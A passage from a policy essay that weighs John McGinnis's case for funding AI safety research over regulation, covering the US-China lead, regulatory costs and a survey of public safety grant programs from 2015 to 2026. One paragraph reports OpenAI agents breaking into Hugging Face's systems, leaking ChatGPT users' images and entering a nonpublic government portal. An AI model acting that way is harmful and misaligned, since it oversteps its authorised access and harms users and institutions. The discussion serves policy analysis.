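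Abiri explains the convergence by the ease with which AI spreads. Methods become more efficient, so followers need less computing. Developers published two thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023. Researchers change jobs often, and 47 percent of the leading ones took their first degrees in China. (McGinnis would have seen this as a reason to give such researchers green cards.) The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model that matched one of OpenAI's, though Abiri concedes that the full development probably cost much more.

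The percentages exaggerate how far China has caught up. When two models approach a perfect score, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one remains well ahead on harder problems. Measuring the gap in time avoids this distortion, and China still lags by that measure. American companies lose each advantage within months and then gain another.

A steady lag can also mean a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a developer with a seven-month lead has models that can complete tasks twice as long as its rival's models can. If it doubles every four months, the same lead means tasks 3.4 times as long. Abiri, writing in 2025, could not take account of the acceleration since.

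The American advantage is larger in computing capacity than in models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. This compares only two sites, but it roughly agrees with Abiri's tenfold figure for the two countries. The gap also counts against his view that export controls have achieved little, since China has plenty of energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

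If the tenfold gap in computing carried over fully to training, Chinese developers would be about 17 months behind, since the computing used for leading models grows fivefold a year. The actual lag is seven months. On that assumption, they make up the other ten months somehow, perhaps by concentrating their computing on fewer projects, using it more efficiently, or learning from American models. An American slowdown would make learning from those models harder.

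Abiri is therefore right that no burst of speed secures the lead for good, but wrong to suggest that the lead is already vanishing. The point he gets right most weakens the promise to fix problems later. If American companies have to re-establish their lead every few months, they will never be far enough ahead to slow down safely.

### What rules cost, and whether they drive AI abroad

Abiri's evidence that rules place little burden on companies is weaker. He reports that 67 percent of companies in a pilot of the federal AI Risk Management Framework found that it streamlined their internal reviews. The framework is voluntary, so this finding is little evidence about binding rules, and his footnote links only to the framework's general web page. He also cites British financial companies that tested products in a regulatory "sandbox" and raised 15 percent more money. A sandbox offers companies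 advice and sometimes relief from rules, so it is very different from the regulation McGinnis opposed.

His example from medicine supports both sides. The median time to approve a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so the improvement shows that a well-staffed regulator can work faster. But even 9.9 months is longer than the American lead in AI. An AI regulator would have to work much faster than the drug regulator to avoid the loss that supporters of restraint fear.

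McGinnis wrote in 2017 that restricting AI in the United States "would only allow other nations to advance AI faster." Domestic rules slow American developers, but they speed up foreign ones only if people, money or computers move abroad. There is little good direct evidence of such movement in frontier AI. The nearest comparison is European privacy law. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. These losses are large, but they do not show that developers went abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's lag in technology much more to fragmented capital markets and obstacles to moving between jobs than to its digital rules.

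Rules on what companies may sell can also leave development where it is, because a company can release its product in the regulated market later, or not at all. In 2024 Apple and Meta both postponed AI features in the European Union and blamed its regulations, but neither had been developing its main models there in order to sell them there.

California provides a small test within the United States of whether regulation drives AI developers away. In 2025 it passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in the state. But the law is light, and it would still have applied to them if they had moved and kept serving Californian customers, so their staying supports disclosure rules more than licensing.

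Electricity may matter more than safety law in driving AI developers abroad. In its 2025 advice to the government, which Abiri quotes, Anthropic warned that an energy shortage might force American developers overseas. Government policy has also deliberately moved computing abroad. According to Foreign Affairs, Sacks justified selling advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win the race, an argument also used to keep developers free of rules at home.

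### Whether China regulates its own developers

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass security assessments, register their algorithms and uphold "core socialist values" before offering many generative AI services to the public, though supporters of restraint sometimes write as if these companies faced no rules. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months. Abiri rightly cites the delay as evidence that China is no "wild west." But the delay also counts against his claim that rules do little to slow a country down, because six months is nearly the whole gap between the United States and China in AI. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardized the paperwork.

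China's rules also show the pressure of the race. An early draft would have required a license for every service, but regulators dropped that requirement before the final version. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted by Abiri, calls the result "strategically lenient." Each government cites the other to explain why it can't do more. In 2026 Chinese authorities were reportedly discussing limits on foreigners' access to some Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Hsu in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*. Those limits would do more to protect China's position than to improve safety.

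Alvin Graylin of Stanford flatly rejects the idea that China would race on if America slowed down, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States could regulate AI at home, as China and European countries do, without stifling competition. China's record supports the claim about regulation better than the claim about racing. China has delayed its companies' products and stayed within months of the frontier, but that doesn't show that Beijing would give up a chance to take the lead. Abiri himself notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and revisions to its rules.

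### Whether being first makes a country safer

Abiri's third objection is that, regardless of the size of the lead, a country that hurries endangers itself as well as its rivals. In the near term, he argues, AI without safeguards gives adversaries tools for cyberattacks and disinformation. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually a race could produce systems that nobody controls.

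The events of 2026 support McGinnis on the first stage. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to LawAI, OpenAI's agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. McGinnis had expected malevolent AI to come from less free societies, but the best-documented case came from a leading American company. Chinese companies may have had similar accidents and kept them quiet, so the comparison is better evidence of openness than of which country is more careful.

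A defender of McGinnis would answer that the most advanced AI is also the best defense against such attacks, and Amodei agrees that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for this. That is a good reason to want careful owners to have capable AI, but it does not ensure that the owners will be careful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not gone on sale, so a rule like China's, which applies only to products, would not have covered them. Amodei's proposed law would cover models from the start of training or internal use, so it is more useful against such accidents but also more likely to slow the leading companies.

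## What happened when governments funded AI safety research, 2015 to 2026

Governments did eventually give grants for safe AI, the half of McGinnis's argument that politicians left out, but a private donor, Elon Musk, did so first. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Soon afterwards Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk had paid for much of what McGinnis had proposed by 2017, when McGinnis called him a bad social planner for wanting regulation.

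### A private trial run

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 of this. Musk had capped his share of the round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would go unfunded without its money, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

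The competition resembled the 2010 design in most respects. Outside experts read the proposals in two rounds, a panel made the final choice, and FLI reserved $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising. But applicants did not have to advance AI. The winners included three projects on learning what people want by watching what they do, one on keeping weapons under human control, and one on the economics of automation.

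Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that after a year and a half the grants had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organized or attended 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member who had helped run the competition, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments and was hardly neutral. The number of papers also doesn't show that any AI system became safer.

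Open Philanthropy also began to worry that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Any program that funds research based on its label runs this risk, and McGinnis's would have too.

One grant went to Paul Christiano, who proposed to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done. Two years later he helped develop the training technique that led to ChatGPT. The panel had chosen a researcher worth funding, though its grant may have had nothing to do with the technique.

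### American public money

In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council published a strategic plan for federal AI research. One of its seven strategies was to make AI safe and secure. The plan discussed software that rewrites itself and called for research on how to monitor such systems and keep their goals intact, but it gave no agency money to do that research.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, opened a dedicated AI safety program in February 2023, thirteen years after the essay. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine projects a year, with at most $1.5 million for each. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, gave NSF $5 million to distribute through the program, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

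NSF is the American agency most like the NIH, and outside scientists review its proposals in much the same way. It announced awards totaling $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or general machine learning methods, and only two were clearly about models that generate text or other content. The program began modestly, as McGinnis wanted, but its second deadline, in January 2024, was its last, and NSF has archived the call.

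The larger projects could run for up to four years, which is normal for university research but a very long time in AI.

The next American program came from the Trump administration, which wanted fewer rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it misbehaves), and robustness against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, traces its AI Forge program to that call (DARPA 2026). It developed the program with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and consulted eight leading AI companies at a workshop in January 2026.

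*DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), Govly's listing of DARPA's request for information, describes university projects of $750,000 to $3 million that last no more than a year. A one-year limit suits the pace of the field much better than NSF's four years. Universities submit abstracts, and the best go on to a "Pitch Day," according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed that 129 institutions had joined by late August 2026, but no project was under way by then.

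AI Forge comes closer to McGinnis's whole position than any other government effort, because the same administration opposed strict rules and offered grants for research on safeguards. It is too new to have results.

### British public money

Britain has spent more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, tests new models and gives grants. AISI chose 20 projects for its first scheme, which covered what AI might do to systems such as financial markets and power grids. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money, and AISI pays recipients monthly in arrears if they report on agreed milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Those conditions are a sensible answer to Open Philanthropy's worry about relabeled work, though an applicant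 can easily claim that a project needs the money.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes this process and reports that the fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

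This is McGinnis's peer review on a larger scale, and the demand for it was obvious. Ministers promised a second round when they announced the awards on February 20, 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

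In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's own testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The testing had produced more results than the grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The 60 grant-funded research projects had been running for eight months at most. McGinnis wanted funding to follow results, and a government that applies his rule will tend to favor work that produces results quickly.

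### The program that changed its mind

Britain's other experiment is the most instructive for McGinnis's proposal. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, started a program called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the program had a budget of £59 million and that nine teams were working on applications.

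Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in settings where safety is critical. Suppose an AI is to help run a power grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. The AI then proposes a way of running the grid and supplies a proof that the plan stays within those limits. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid, but engineers can inspect that model, whereas nobody can inspect a neural network's intentions.

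Part of the program was to develop the machine learning this would require. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for a single team. This was close to what McGinnis had in mind, public money for more capable AI with safeguards built in.

ARIA canceled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, the program's director said that, after watching four or five successive models improve at software research, they expected many of the necessary abilities to come "online soon by default." On that forecast, a public team would have spent £18 million on something the companies were about to produce anyway. ARIA moved its effort to the mathematical tools and later toward uses in cybersecurity and chip design, according to *Safeguarded AI*.

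ARIA could change course this fast because it gives its program directors unusual freedom. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* praises the directors' ability to stop work as well as expand it. This approach is closer to Shane Legg's venture-capital model than to the NIH's. A peer-review panel might never have stopped the project, because panels usually meet to choose among applications, not to ask whether the call for applications still makes sense.

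| Program | Who chooses | Must projects advance AI? | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | Expert reviewers and a panel | No | $4 million kept for a later stage |
| NSF, 2023 | Outside scientists and NSF staff | No | None after the two planned rounds |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Expert reviewers and a board | No | £15 million to £27 million before the first awards, then no second round expected in 2026 |
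| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | Mainly the program director | In one part, which ARIA canceled | Redirected |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Abstracts, then a pitch day | No, but DARPA hopes for faster adoption | Too early to tell |

Funders have readily adopted expert review and starting small, but McGinnis's requirement that every project advance AI has almost disappeared. ARIA's experience suggests that this is because, by 2025, companies were supplying AI capability faster than a public agency could run a competition for it. In 2010 a government could still reasonably think that capable AI needed its help.

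### Public money beside company money

FLI's first grants, NSF's planned budget, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI total roughly $140 million over a decade. Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $10 billion, averages about $109 million a day. At that rate, the company spends the four programs' combined total in 31 hours, or in just under three days if the new £120 million for AISI is included.

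The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, and a university can hire a researcher for far less than a company pays. A fairer comparison would use what companies spend on making their own models safe, but they don't publish comparable figures. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near that share. Even 1 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would be $50 million, more than the funding for the whole Alignment Project.

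McGinnis expected public support to encourage developers to take safety seriously. Grants of £1 million cannot do that for the leading companies, because none of them would change its plans to win one. Companies have even helped fund the government's grants, with OpenAI supplying a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributing.

Small grants matter more at universities than at leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the FLI projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that many mathematicians, economists and computer scientists will work on safety for amounts that would be trivial to a leading company. The grants have probably had more influence on who works on the problem than on how companies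 build AI.

### Safety money and capability money

A safety program can go wrong in two ways. It may help careless developers build more powerful AI, which is the capability spillover in the toy race, or it may waste money on improvements that would have come with more powerful AI anyway.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found signs of the second problem. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then checked how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with this capability score.

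Scores on several safety tests correlated closely with how capable a model was. The correlation was about 0.8 for a test of moral judgment and for one on whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore appear to make progress on safety by training a larger model. But more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, because they had more of it. One common measure of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, correlated almost perfectly with capability, while another hardly correlated at all.

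These correlations come from comparing finished models, not research projects, so they don't show how much a safety grant helps careless developers. They do show which results a grant should not pay for. NSF had already adopted a similar rule in its 2023 call, which excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. McGinnis wanted projects that advanced AI and included safeguards, and a panel following NSF's rule would have questioned whether many of them qualified.

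Some newer research does separate the two. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject, even after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it to them, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. This is about as clear a separation as safety work achieves, because a careless developer gains nothing from it except the safeguard. But the models were small, and the method doesn't help with dangers that come from a model's reasoning ability rather than its knowledge of particular facts.

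The Alignment Project's own grants range more widely. One supports economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and incentives around AI systems, work that seems unlikely to speed up training. Another supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training more predictable. Their optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers, should settle on solutions with known probabilities, and developers might then steer it away from unsafe ones. Their project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will want to use it whether or not they are careful about safety.

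That is not necessarily a reason to refuse the grant. In the toy race, a subsidy can do more good than harm even with substantial spillover when careful projects are well behind. But somebody has to estimate the spillover first, and the published criteria for the Alignment Project do not include such an estimate. DARPA treats spillover as a benefit. Its *AI Forge* hypothesizes that research on interpretability, control and robustness will speed the adoption of AI by industry and government. That may well be right, since people use tools more when they trust them. Faster adoption would also bring AI companies more revenue, some of which would go into building more powerful models.

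### Whether panels can pick good projects

McGinnis's plan depended on experts recognizing good work that officials could not specify. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this in *TASTE*, which uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with the better one in each pair chosen by experts. They estimate that a human judge agrees with the experts' choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best AI model they tried agreed 60 percent of the time.

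A panel should do better than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had a 77 percent chance of being right and erred independently, a majority would be right 87 percent of the time, and a majority of five would be right 92 percent of the time. Reviewers who trained in the same few places tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. The 77 percent figure also measures agreement with other experts, who could all be wrong about which research will matter.

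The NIH, McGinnis's model, has a longer record. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with review scores one standard deviation worse earned 15 percent fewer citations, even after allowing for the applicants' earlier achievements. Fang and colleagues (2016) found that scores predicted very little among grants in the best-scoring fifth. Panels seem able to tell strong proposals from weak ones but not to rank the strong ones, which is a serious limit when money is short. The Alignment Project funded about one application in thirteen, so it must have turned down many that were as good as those it accepted.

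FLI's competition shows how much funding decisions can depend on who reviews the proposals. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Four received grants, more than a tenth of all the projects FLI funded.

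The process may also have steered the first safety grants away from the technology that most needed them, deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Prompted by early reviewers, FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat underrepresented among the winners.

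Keeping funding decisions independent is another difficulty. In 2015 the field was so small that the head of one applicant organization shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, as GiveWell disclosed. The field and the interests at stake have both grown since. Yoshua Bengio is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and a nonprofit he founded received one of its grants. Nothing suggests that he had a say in that award. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford remaining chair of ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this a "clear conflict of interest".

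McGinnis did not consider that the experts on his panels might work for the companies concerned, or hope to work for them. Regulators who rely on outside experts face the same problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer either policy.

### Grants and rules together

The European Union both funds and regulates AI. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models. If a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer must test it for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act exempts military AI and systems developed solely for scientific research, so it avoids two of McGinnis's objections to strict rules. The European Commission also invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programs, though only a small part goes to safety.

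The European Commission combined funding with regulation in a contract worth about €9 million that it put out to tender in 2025. The contract pays outside specialists to help the regulator judge risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. McGinnis had argued that government should fund research because it didn't know what to require, whereas the Commission is paying for knowledge it can use to enforce a requirement.

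The British government has the money and the knowledge but no such law, so AISI can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Companies have let it in so far, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the arrangement under threat. AISI's researchers may discover a dangerous fault before a release, and they might persuade or embarrass the company into fixing it, but the decision is the company's. A grant program likewise can't make anyone use the safeguards it finds.

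By the end of 2026, American policy was moving toward combining funding with regulation. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In early December, Congress had before it three more ambitious proposals that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already sits (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Such a regulator would need the tests and methods that AI Forge is supposed to fund.

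No government that funded safety research treated the funding as a reason to give up regulation permanently. McGinnis's case for subsidy rather than regulation was strongest when nobody knew what a rule should require, and each successful grant makes that less true. If a funded team finds a reliable way to check that a model's safeguards work, a government can require the check, and companies can no longer object that nobody knows how to do it.
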